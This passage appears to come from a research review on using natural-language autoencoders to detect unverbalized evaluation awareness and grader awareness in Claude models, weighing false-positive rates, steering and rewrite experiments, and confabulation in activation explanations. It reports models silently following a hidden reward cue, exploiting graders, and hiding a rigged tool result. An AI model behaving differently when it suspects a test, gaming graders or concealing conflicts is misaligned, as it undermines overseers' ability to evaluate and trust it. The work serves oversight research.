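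With 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used an LLM. But this comparison favours the human sample. Some datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered more than half of the data that defined the correct answer.

A team with millions of explanations could hand-code only a tiny fraction of them, and that sample would contain few examples of a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears in 3% of all explanations from ordinary transcripts and 6% of those from test transcripts, and people code 500 independent explanations from each group. They would expect to find 15 examples in the ordinary group and 30 in the test group. Even if they coded every explanation correctly, a standard significance test at the 5% level would fail to detect this doubling about 37% of the time.

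## Controlled manipulations: do the counts move when the cause is changed?

Hand-coding can show that a count describes the explanations correctly. But a count of explanations that mention a suspected test is also meant to indicate whether the model believes it is in a test, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead change something that should strengthen or weaken that belief, then check whether the count rises or falls as predicted.

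The method works only if the change affects the belief and doesn't affect the count in some other way. Suppose a team rewrites an exam question as a casual request, and the share of explanations that mention a test falls from 12% to 4%. The model may have become less suspicious, the verbalizer may have stopped writing "exam-style question" because the text no longer looks like one, or the LLM judge may make fewer mistakes on the new explanations.

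Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 with three manipulations. They wanted to detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, where the model takes its situation to be a test but doesn't write that it does.

### The measure

The researchers flagged a transcript if an LLM grader marked at least one of the explanations of 50 random response tokens. The tokens could come from any turn, but not from tool calls, which are commands a model sends to other software. A separate grader checked whether a suspicion appeared in the model's own text.

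The main difficulty, visible in the twelve excerpts above, was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the task's format or subject. Two of the researchers coded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

### The hand check and the control

That agreement figure is weak evidence of how many transcripts the grader flags wrongly. It is compatible with a false positive rate of 3% per explanation. At that rate, by the earlier calculation, the grader would flag about 78% of transcripts without a true member. The rate could also be much lower, because some of the disagreements may have been misses rather than false positives. Even if all 186 explanations had been non-members and the grader had rejected every one, a false positive rate of 1.6% would still be plausible, and at that rate the grader would flag 55% of transcripts without a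 true member.

As a control, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and it flagged two (4%). This control is more informative because it covers 2,500 explanations instead of 186 and measures errors for whole transcripts, so it already reflects any clustering of errors. If the errors were independent, a 4% rate for transcripts would correspond to about one false positive in 1,200 explanations. On this material, the grader must therefore be wrong far less than 3% of the time, or its errors must be concentrated in very few transcripts.

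Two out of 50 is still a small number, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The true rate for such transcripts could be more than three times the observed 4%.

Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations may well have referred to evaluations, in which case the grader applied its rule correctly. But the rule doesn't distinguish a model that is helping to design a test from one that believes it is taking one. If a team reads these two cases, discards them and reports a control rate of zero, it must also read the positives in the evaluations and discard the same kinds of case.

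### Evaluations against ordinary use

For the first manipulation, the researchers compared 16 evaluations with real use. Seven were alignment evaluations, which test for harmful behaviour such as blackmail, and nine were capability evaluations, which measure skills such as programming. Besides the Claude Code transcripts, the controls included random traffic from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. A harder control was traffic Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, because such conversations can resemble alignment evaluations.

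The measure was low but not zero in the controls. It exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16% of the time and no voiced suspicion.

An evaluation can easily exceed a 5% threshold by chance when the control rate is 4%. If every evaluation had 50 transcripts and a true rate of 4%, about a third of the 16, or roughly five, would exceed 5%. Ten or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the evaluations as a group probably do differ from the control, though some of the ten above 5% may not. With 50 transcripts in each group, the 26% on SWE-bench Verified would differ significantly from 4%, but the 16% on destructive coding would not.

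The comparison is also more convincing when the control closely resembles the evaluation. Claude Code sessions are reasonably similar to SWE-bench, and the flagged traffic is reasonably similar to the alignment evaluations. Neither is much like an exam question, so a better control for benchmarks such as GPQA would be real conversations in which students paste multiple-choice questions from their coursework. If the measure flagged those as often as GPQA transcripts, it would be responding to the format.

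### The blackmail evaluation

On the blackmail evaluation, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model voiced it, which the researchers attribute mainly to sampling. This is the only case where the count can be compared with something visible in the model's output.

Suppose the suspicion occupies 60 tokens of a 3,000-token reply. A random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of those 60 in about 64% of transcripts, so the measure would miss more than a third of transcripts even if every explanation inside the passage were positive. In a 300-token reply, the sample would almost certainly include part of the same passage. Reply length can therefore change the percentage even when the model devotes just as many words to its suspicion, so comparing a long programming task with a short exam answer is risky.

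Sampling doesn't explain why even the explanations of neighbouring tokens were negative. An activation may mostly hold information for producing the next few words, so a suspicion the model has just written down may no longer be prominent in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the relationship between voiced suspicion and their measure to future work.

### Steering towards and away from suspicion

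The second manipulation changed the activations directly. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They added the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations at every layer while the model worked. They scaled the vector so that a strength of 1 equalled the average size of an activation at the middle layer, and used strengths of +0.1 and −0.1, which generally left the model's text coherent.

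On all six evaluations tested, steering towards the testing prompt raised the measure and steering away lowered it, even on the exam benchmarks MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model voiced no suspicion. The researchers also reanalysed transcripts from an earlier audit, which had increased negative steering in steps from 0 to −0.1 on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, there was almost no voiced or measured suspicion before steering. On the other three, voiced and measured suspicion both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

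If steering had no effect, the measure would rise on all six evaluations only 1 time in 64. The fall in voiced suspicion on three evaluations is visible without an NLA, and it shows that the vector changed something that affects what the model writes about being tested.

The rise in mentions of testing under positive steering shows that the verbalizer can report such content when it is present, but not that the content was present before steering. The researchers steered at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so they added "undergoing testing" to the verbalizer's own input. A verbalizer that detected this direction would mention tests even if the model made no use of the added information. Negative steering is more informative about whether the content was already present, because it reduced mentions that had occurred without any intervention.

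Still, pushing activations in any direction might disrupt them enough to reduce such mentions. One way to check is to steer with an unrelated vector of the same strength. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, describes such controls in an experiment on behaviour. The researchers steered the model away from three directions related to evaluation awareness and measured how often it misbehaved. One control vector was the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Steering away from one of the three directions clearly increased misbehaviour, but the control vectors had effects of comparable or smaller size, so steering with an unrelated vector can also change behaviour.

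A steering vector can also affect traits that its label doesn't mention. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that a vector contrasting "undergoing testing" with "having a conversation" may also change how conversational and friendly the model is, and reports that its own experiments support this. If an unfriendly or formal style made the verbalizer more likely to write about evaluations, steering could raise the count through style alone.

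### Making the tests look real

For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, one GPQA question gave data from a chemical analysis and asked which of four lettered compounds it came from. In the rewrite, a user said they had made the compound in the lab and were trying to work out which of four it was. The researchers spot-checked that the rewrites preserved the task. A separate Claude grader often, but not always, judged the new version more realistic.

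The measure was equal or lower after the rewrite on all 11 evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that several differences are within noise. A fall from 6 to 3 flagged transcripts out of 50, for example, could easily happen by chance. On some evaluations the measure also had little room to fall, since it cannot go below zero. The results support the prediction because the measure never rose, but the size of the effect on a single evaluation remains uncertain.

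The rewrites changed only the user's messages. The system prompts, which contain general instructions and often describe the tools available, stayed the same because the evaluations depended on them. If something in the system prompt made the model suspicious, the rewrite left that cause in place. A small change in the count on such an evaluation is therefore poor evidence that the measure is insensitive.

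### Changing the words without changing the belief

The rewritten chemistry question differs from the original in more than its realism, because it also has no lettered options and sounds like a person talking. Šekrst and Geld raise the possibility that the activations hold only the layout and no belief about a test. If so, the explanations might still change from a "GPQA-style question" to a request for help with a chemical analysis, which would lower the count.

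The same objection applies to the comparison between evaluations and ordinary use, because the two kinds of text look different. It applies less directly to steering, which left the prompts unchanged. Someone who thinks the measure responds only to layout therefore needs another explanation for the steering results.

All three manipulations also fit a different account, in which the measure might follow the concept of a test in the model's activations, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Benchmark-like text would make the concept more active, realistic text would make it less active, and the steering vector would add or remove it. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts fit this account well, since a conversation about designing evaluations involves the concept without giving the model any reason to think it is being tested. In the later system card, Anthropic warns that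 NLA explanations alone show only that a model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

The manipulations are good evidence against the simpler worry that the count is noise or a fixed habit of the verbalizer. To separate the concept from the belief, a team would have to change one and hold the other constant. It could compare real conversations about designing evaluations with staged ones on the same subject. Or it could put the same multiple-choice question after two different openings, one making clear that a student is revising from an old exam, and compare explanations only at positions where the text is identical. Torrielli and colleagues made that kind of comparison with their secret words. If the counts differed where the text was identical, the difference could not come from a verbalizer that only describes the words at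 that position, though the activation could still carry information about the opening.

Another approach is to edit an explanation and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a different belief. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA explanations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited texts back into activations. They then used the difference between the activations as a steering vector at a single token of the prompt. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did.

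This is stronger evidence that an explanation describes something the model uses, because the edit never explicitly mentions odd answers. However, whether the model answered with even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API. A similar experiment on evaluation awareness could replace "a safety evaluation" with "a real user's request" in the explanations and check whether the model's behavior changes.

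### Relative and absolute readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, but say they have shown only that the measure and the model's belief move in the same direction. A measured awareness of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being evaluated 20% of the time, so they recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

Even the size of a difference is hard to interpret, because one positive explanation is enough to flag a transcript. The same doubling in how often explanations mention tests can therefore have very different effects on the share of flagged transcripts. If positive explanations occur independently, an increase from 1% to 2% of explanations raises the share of flagged transcripts from 39% to 64%. An increase from 5% to 10% raises it only from 92% to 99.5%.

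Comparing counts between two groups also requires the grader's error rates and the length of the replies to be similar in both. This is more likely for two versions of one evaluation than for a programming task and an exam. A comparison of original and rewritten prompts therefore deserves more confidence than a ranking of all 16 evaluations, although rewriting a prompt can also change the length of the model's replies.

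The 26% that Anthropic reports for SWE-bench Verified is more cautiously described as the share of problems on which at least one of 50 explanations per transcript referred to a test. Many readers will instead take it as an absolute level.

### Other versions of the measure

Anthropic has used several versions of this measure in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, a month before the NLA paper, and the card for Claude Mythos 5 appeared in June. They differ from the paper in where they sample and what they count:

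| Use | Positions explained | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, evaluation awareness | The colon after "Assistant" in each turn | Share of turns |
| NLA paper, evaluation awareness | 50 random response tokens, without tool calls | Share of transcripts with at least one positive |
| Mythos 5, evaluation awareness | 300 random tokens from the model's turns, with tool calls | Share of tokens |
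| Mythos 5, grader awareness | 50 random tokens from the model's text | Share of transcripts that pass a second grader |

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the colon because the model often stores information there about its upcoming reply. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model puts the target through many invented situations. An LLM judge removed transcripts in which the scenario or system prompt openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 7.6% showed evaluation awareness, usually without the model saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous turns would raise the result to 17%.

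The control for this version was larger than the one in the NLA paper, with about 2,700 turns from 465 Claude Code transcripts. Seven of those turns (0.3%) showed unvoiced awareness. Anthropic cautions that false signs of awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. The rate also depended heavily on the unit of counting, as unvoiced awareness appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations but in a majority of complete audits, some of which ended with open discussion of the evaluation.

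Sampling 300 tokens for Mythos 5 would have raised the false positive rate under the older rule, which flagged a transcript for any positive token. If independent errors produced the 4% control rate at 50 tokens, the rate at 300 would be about 22%. The newer figure measures the share of tokens with signs of awareness, so looking at more tokens doesn't raise the expected share of false positives. However, a short but clear suspicion adds little to this figure. Percentages from the two versions are not comparable.

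Anthropic compared the Mythos 5 measure with two others. The first used probes to measure how strongly the model's activations pointed in three directions related to testing and observation. For the second, Anthropic asked the model after each transcript how likely it was, from 0 to 1, that the conversation had been a synthetic evaluation. All three measures distinguished audits from real sessions. They also rose with the suspiciousness of the scenario, which another Claude model rated from 1 to 10. A question about money and happiness scored 1, while a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material scored 9 or 10. Because Anthropic compared existing scenarios rather than running a controlled manipulation, the subject matter could account for part of the trend.

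The three measures agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed the most awareness. The probes scored audits built from real Claude Code sessions about the same as the real sessions, but the NLA measure and the model's own ratings were markedly higher for the audits. Anthropic suggests the measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be noisy or biased. Part of the disagreement may also come from how the scores were combined. The probe measure took the highest value among the 300 tokens, so a brief peak could raise it, while the NLA measure took a share of all 300.

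Asking the model directly also has problems. Anthropic notes that the question itself may prompt a model to conclude that it was in an evaluation when it hadn't considered this before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a deceptive model could lie. They speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to the first problem because it receives a single activation rather than the whole transcript.

Anthropic also adapted the measure to grader awareness, meaning signs that a model in training is thinking about how its work will be scored. After the first grader coded the 50 explanations, a second grader received the positive ones, the text around them, and a summary of the transcript and training task. It decided whether each case was real and whether the model was merely aware of a grader or trying to exploit it. This step can remove false positives, such as conversations about designing evaluations,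 but it also lets information from outside the explanations influence the count. If the summary makes one type of task look more likely to involve a grader, the second grader may confirm more cases for that type.

Anthropic found more grader awareness in programming tasks that it had classified as easier to exploit, and probes on the same tokens showed the same pattern. It then rewrote some of these training prompts to resemble real use. Certain habits of presentation, such as declaring that the user's instructions had been followed, became less common, but the NLA measure of grader awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also influence these habits. The result would have been the same if the NLA measure had missed part of the fall in grader awareness.

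## Checks against the source: are the counted explanations true?

Changing the model's situation shows whether a count changes with its supposed cause, but not how many of the counted explanations are true. Researchers can partly check this directly, because they have the text the model was reading and can compare an explanation's claims about the text with the text itself.

### Comparing claims with the text

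Most explanations mix true and false claims, so researchers have an LLM judge split each one into single claims. The judge reads the source text up to the token the explanation is about and decides whether that text supports each claim. The supported share is the number of supported claims divided by the number judged. The judge can't check a claim that the situation "looks staged" to the model, because the text is the same whether or not the model suspects a test.

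*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses three verdicts. A claim is supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text rules it out, and unsupported otherwise. The judge must quote the passage behind every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict, so a person can easily check those verdicts. The paper excludes predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, since neither can be checked against the text before the token.

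A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the model. In the secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, the right word appeared in many explanations but in almost none of the transcripts, so a source check would have rejected nearly all of those correct explanations. Source checks suit categories that concern the text, such as "Korean history", but are misleading for information the model holds or infers that the text doesn't mention.

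The judge also makes mistakes, and its false acceptances matter most when few claims are true. Suppose it marks 7.4% of claims as supported and recognises 90% of those that are. The true figure is 8.2% if it never accepts a false claim, but 2.8% if it accepts 5% of false claims. Most claims are false in either case, but a comparison between two verbalizers could easily be wrong.

### Themes, names and details

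Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this check on the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, using ordinary text similar to what models see in early training. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that could be checked against the text, judged whether the text supported each one, and rated how specific it was. For a passage about Korean historical records, a theme claim might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim might name a Korean king, and a detail claim might quote a sentence. The researchers who ran the Carthage experiment report that, for this NLA, the text supported 64% of theme claims, 28% of entity claims and 24% of detail claims.

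The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. In one case, the NLA named a specific historical source that the passage did not mention, although the passage was about records of that kind. This error would make a count of explanations that mention the source wrong, but would not affect a count of explanations about Korean history.

One likely reason for this pattern is that the activation no longer holds the specifics. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained simple classifiers to read information directly from the activations that a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B explains. After correction for chance, their accuracy was about 18% for the general subject of the text and about 6% for specific facts. If a fact is missing from the activation, a verbalizer trained to write in a detailed style has to leave it out or invent it.

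Themes also have an easier test to pass, because a vague claim is true of many texts. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim *c* is by the fraction μ(*c*) of all activations that it is true of:

*I*(*c*) = −log μ(*c*)

A claim that is true of half of all activations carries 1 bit of information, and one that is true of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. "The model is processing text" is always true, so it carries none. A verbalizer could raise its supported share just by writing more claims like this, so a high supported share for themes needs to be compared with chance.

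### Mostly false, yet informative

Lek and colleagues applied their check to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They also measured how much information a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could extract from an explanation without seeing the source text. The model answered questions about the text's topic, its language, whether it contained a certain name, and similar features. Each question had between 2 and 14 possible answers. In another task, the model had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

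| NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation tokens in such claims | Questions answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

These results are compatible because a false claim can still help a reader find the right answer. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three different real names for him, all wrong. But a reader would know from it that the text was about a person's real name, which is enough to answer a question about the topic or recognise the continuation.

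Whether such errors affect a count depends on how broad the category is. An explanation like this one would be a correct addition to a count for "a person's real name", but an error in a count of explanations that mention someone called Ellis, one of the invented names. At the 28% rate for entities, if 100 explanations name a particular king, the king would really appear in about 28 of the source texts.

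Longer training did not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained. Lek and colleagues used the same method to train NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose. Across training, reconstruction accuracy correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combined false claims and writing defects.

Lek and colleagues trace part of this to the reward. Let *μ*(*z*) be the average of all the activations that could have led to explanation *z*, with each activation scaled to length 1. The lowest average squared error that any reconstructor can reach is:

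minimum error = 2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. If an explanation narrows the possibilities to two activations that point in opposite directions, their average is zero and the error is 2, the same as if all directions were equally likely. The usual reward therefore gives no credit for ruling out the other directions. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded explanations that helped it remove the noise. This lowered the share of false claims in the NLA for Gemma-3-12B from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the explanations were about as useful to the reader. Two verbalizers for the same model can therefore differ considerably in their share of false claims, and a difference between their counts may come from the training method.

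### Why the reconstruction score can't replace the check

A variation on the Carthage experiment suggests that the reconstruction score doesn't tell researchers which explanations to trust, although it has the advantages of requiring no judge and existing for every explanation. The same researchers had Claude fill the warm-start summaries for a Qwen2.5-7B NLA with false statements, and then trained the NLA as usual. Its final fraction of variance explained was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained from normal summaries. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the claims against the source texts and gave partial credit, rated 0.7% of this NLA's claims as true, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

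A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. The last snippet of an explanation, which describes the final token, matters most for reconstruction, and an NLA trained on only those snippets reached 0.67. The normal NLA's share of true claims also fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reinforcement learning that followed the warm start. Denamganaï takes these results as a sign that training for reconstruction does not select against false claims.

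Dingeto tested the same idea by changing one claim in an explanation to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference. The test misses a lot, since a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But if the test detected specific claims at the same rate, the corrected share would still be only about 7.5%. Rewording the whole explanation hardly affected the score, whereas masking its content words made it much worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject.

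Denamganaï found that a correct account beat one with a single falsified claim only 60.2% of the time. A separate language model made the falsified versions by changing one or two words, for example "trademark" to "copyright". These changes increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while describing a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true account worsened the reconstruction more than falsifying one of its claims did.

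The 60.2% probably understates how well the reconstructor can do when the original claims are true. Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanation was correct, but Lek and colleagues found that more than nine in ten claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported. If "trademark" was already false, the test compared two false explanations and had no right answer. The reconstructor also seems to hold more information than its score reflects. A small classifier trained on its output distinguished original explanations from superficially altered ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the usual score. Denamganaï has not yet tested the classifier on the falsified claims.

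### How shared errors enter a count

For a category that concerns the text, the effect of explanation errors has the same form as the effect of coding errors. Let φ be the share of texts in which the concept is really present. The verbalizer mentions the concept in a fraction *a* of those texts and in a fraction *b* of the others. The share of explanations that mention it is then:

θ = *a* × φ + *b* × (1 − φ)

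This θ is the true share from the earlier sections, the one a perfect coder would report. Suppose a verbalizer mentions law in 60% of its explanations of legal texts and in 2% of its explanations of other texts. If 5% of the texts are legal, 4.9% of the explanations will mention law, and the verbalizer will look accurate because its omissions and false mentions nearly cancel. If 10% are legal, the figure is 7.8%. Doubling the share of legal texts therefore multiplies the share of explanations that mention law by only 1.6.

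Generating more explanations makes the 7.8% more precise without bringing it closer to 10%, because they all come from the same verbalizer.

As with coding errors, comparisons are safer only when both rates are the same in both conditions. For law, researchers can check this by having people code some of the source texts and estimating both rates in each condition. For "the model suspects a test", researchers can't estimate *a* and *b* because nobody can observe φ.

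### What repetition adds

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their rule of trusting a claim more when it recurs over neighbouring tokens. They generated explanations for the last 10 tokens of each text, then counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Specificity may explain some of this, because themes are easier to repeat than exact quotations and are also more often true. A stricter test would compare recurring and non-recurring claims at the same level of specificity.

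The strength of repetition as evidence also depends on what else could cause it. Suppose that a true claim has a 50% chance of reappearing at any other token and that an accidental false claim has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, two reappearances multiply the odds that the claim is true by 100. But a false claim that the verbalizer makes habitually may also reappear 50% of the time, and then repetition is no evidence that it is true. The template word "Structured", for example, would pass any test of recurrence.

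Dingeto found a more troubling kind of repetition in small artificial experiments. He trained verbalizers and reconstructors on stories and market scenes built from templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed what he calls private codes, false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Such a code could recur reliably and vary with something real in the activation while describing it incorrectly. A team that counted it would see an orderly difference between conditions but mislabel the cause.

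The evidence from real NLAs is more reassuring. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the private codes mostly failed, because a code works only if both halves have learned it. Denamganaï had a separate model reword the explanations of a released NLA, and the median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in an explanation from another conversation did. Accuracy also fell little when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations or translated them into French. These tests make widespread codes unlikely, though they could miss a code in one rare word.

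Repetition is stronger evidence when it comes from verbalizers trained on summaries from different models. Anthropic's NLAs learned their style from summaries written by Claude, while Lek and colleagues used summaries written by a Qwen model. If both kinds of NLA describe the same activations as involving a test, the wording of Claude's summaries is less likely to be the cause. The two kinds may still share other biases, since each verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study.

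### Mismatched explanations

A team can measure how much of the support is due to chance by running the judge once more with each explanation paired with a randomly chosen text. If 64% of claims about themes fit their own text and 40% also fit a random one, only 24 percentage points of the support are specific to the text. If only 5% fit a random one, nearly all of the support would be specific to the text. The 40% and 5% are invented for illustration.

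Comparing each text with its own explanation is a more useful check on counts than comparing totals. If 10% of texts concern law and 10% of explanations mention it, the totals agree, but they would also agree if the verbalizer mentioned law in a random tenth of its explanations. In that case, both the text and its explanation would concern law in about 1% of pairs, the same as after shuffling the explanations among the texts. If the figure is 8% for the real pairs and 1% after shuffling, the explanations mention law mostly when the texts concern it.

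Random texts are an easy test because an explanation can pass by getting only the subject right. Lek and colleagues made a harder test from 658 pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to some question. For example, a pair could be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?" Without an explanation, the reader was at chance. With the explanation of the right text, late in training, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. With the explanation of the partner text, that probability fell to between 0.08 and 0.20, as it should if the explanation describes the partner. Explanations full of false claims can therefore carry some specific information beyond the subject.

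### Descriptions from the text alone

Mismatched explanations show whether a verbalizer responds to its input, but not whether it adds anything to what a reader of the text would have written anyway. To test that, the team needs descriptions from a language model that sees the text but never the activation. The instructions for the warm-start summaries suit this purpose well because they produce the same style. The team codes these descriptions and the verbalizer's explanations with the same codebook and compares the counts.

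Suppose 12% of NLA explanations from a coding test mention a test, compared with 4% in ordinary use. If descriptions written from the text alone mention one at rates of 11% and 4%, the text can explain almost all of the difference. The model may still suspect a test, but the count is not evidence that it does. If the text-only rates are 5% and 4%, summarizing the text does not explain the NLA's higher figure. That figure could come from information in the activation or from a habit of the verbalizer that the text-only model lacks. The comparison is imperfect because the text-only model sees every word, while an activation holds only part of that information.

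Results summarised by Denamganaï suggest that this control is often worth running. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) found that a model could solve existing tests of verbalizers from the transcript alone, and that verbalizers often reported their own knowledge instead of that of the model under study. Another analysis concluded that the released NLAs largely summarise their input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their quantitative tests, which they use only to compare NLAs with each other. Denamganaï's comparisons have the same limitation, because anyone with the transcript could identify the falsified claims, and he has not yet run that control.

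To rule out clues from the text, Denamganaï proposes keeping a transcript fixed and steering the model's activations in different directions while it reads. The text-only model would then receive identical inputs and could do no better than chance, so any difference in the NLA's counts would have to come from the activations. Researchers would still need separate evidence that steering had produced the intended state, for example from how the model continues the text. They would also need to check that the steered activations resembled those the verbalizer had learned to describe.

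### The dispute over reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that single claims are unreliable, but defend treating a recurring theme as a hypothesis and looking for support from another method. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then returned to it. An attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. The researchers don't have this kind of confirmation for evaluation awareness, so they rely on relative comparisons and on the manipulations described in the previous section. They also argue that an unprompted mention of a concept is better evidence than the answer to a direct question.

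Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction rewards an explanation for identifying an activation, whether or not the explanation is true. They imagine an explanation that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. The claim about softening bad news, which is the part that matters for counting what models intend, could then be false or missing without making the reconstruction less accurate.

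The two sides interpret one of the original experiments differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They concluded that the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones to a limited degree, although the results were noisy. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this pattern if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, since true claims are on average the closest. Denamganaï's falsified accounts, which stay on the subject and are hard to reject, favour their interpretation.

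Šekrst and Geld also think that the advice to confirm themes by other methods is most sound for the themes that least need confirming. A theme about the language of a reply is easy to confirm, but researchers most want the tool for themes that are harder to confirm, such as a hidden aim or an unspoken suspicion. This objection is strong against treating a high reconstruction score as proof of a count. It is weaker against a count that passes the mismatched and text-only controls, because those controls don't depend on the score.

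Neither side has an error rate for claims about the model's own processing. The 64%, 28% and 24% apply to claims about the text, not to claims such as "the model suspects a test". Claims of this second kind could be less reliable, because no one can correct them against a transcript. Denamganaï points out that they could instead be more reliable, if the activation at that position encodes the model's intentions more distinctly than the details of what it has read.
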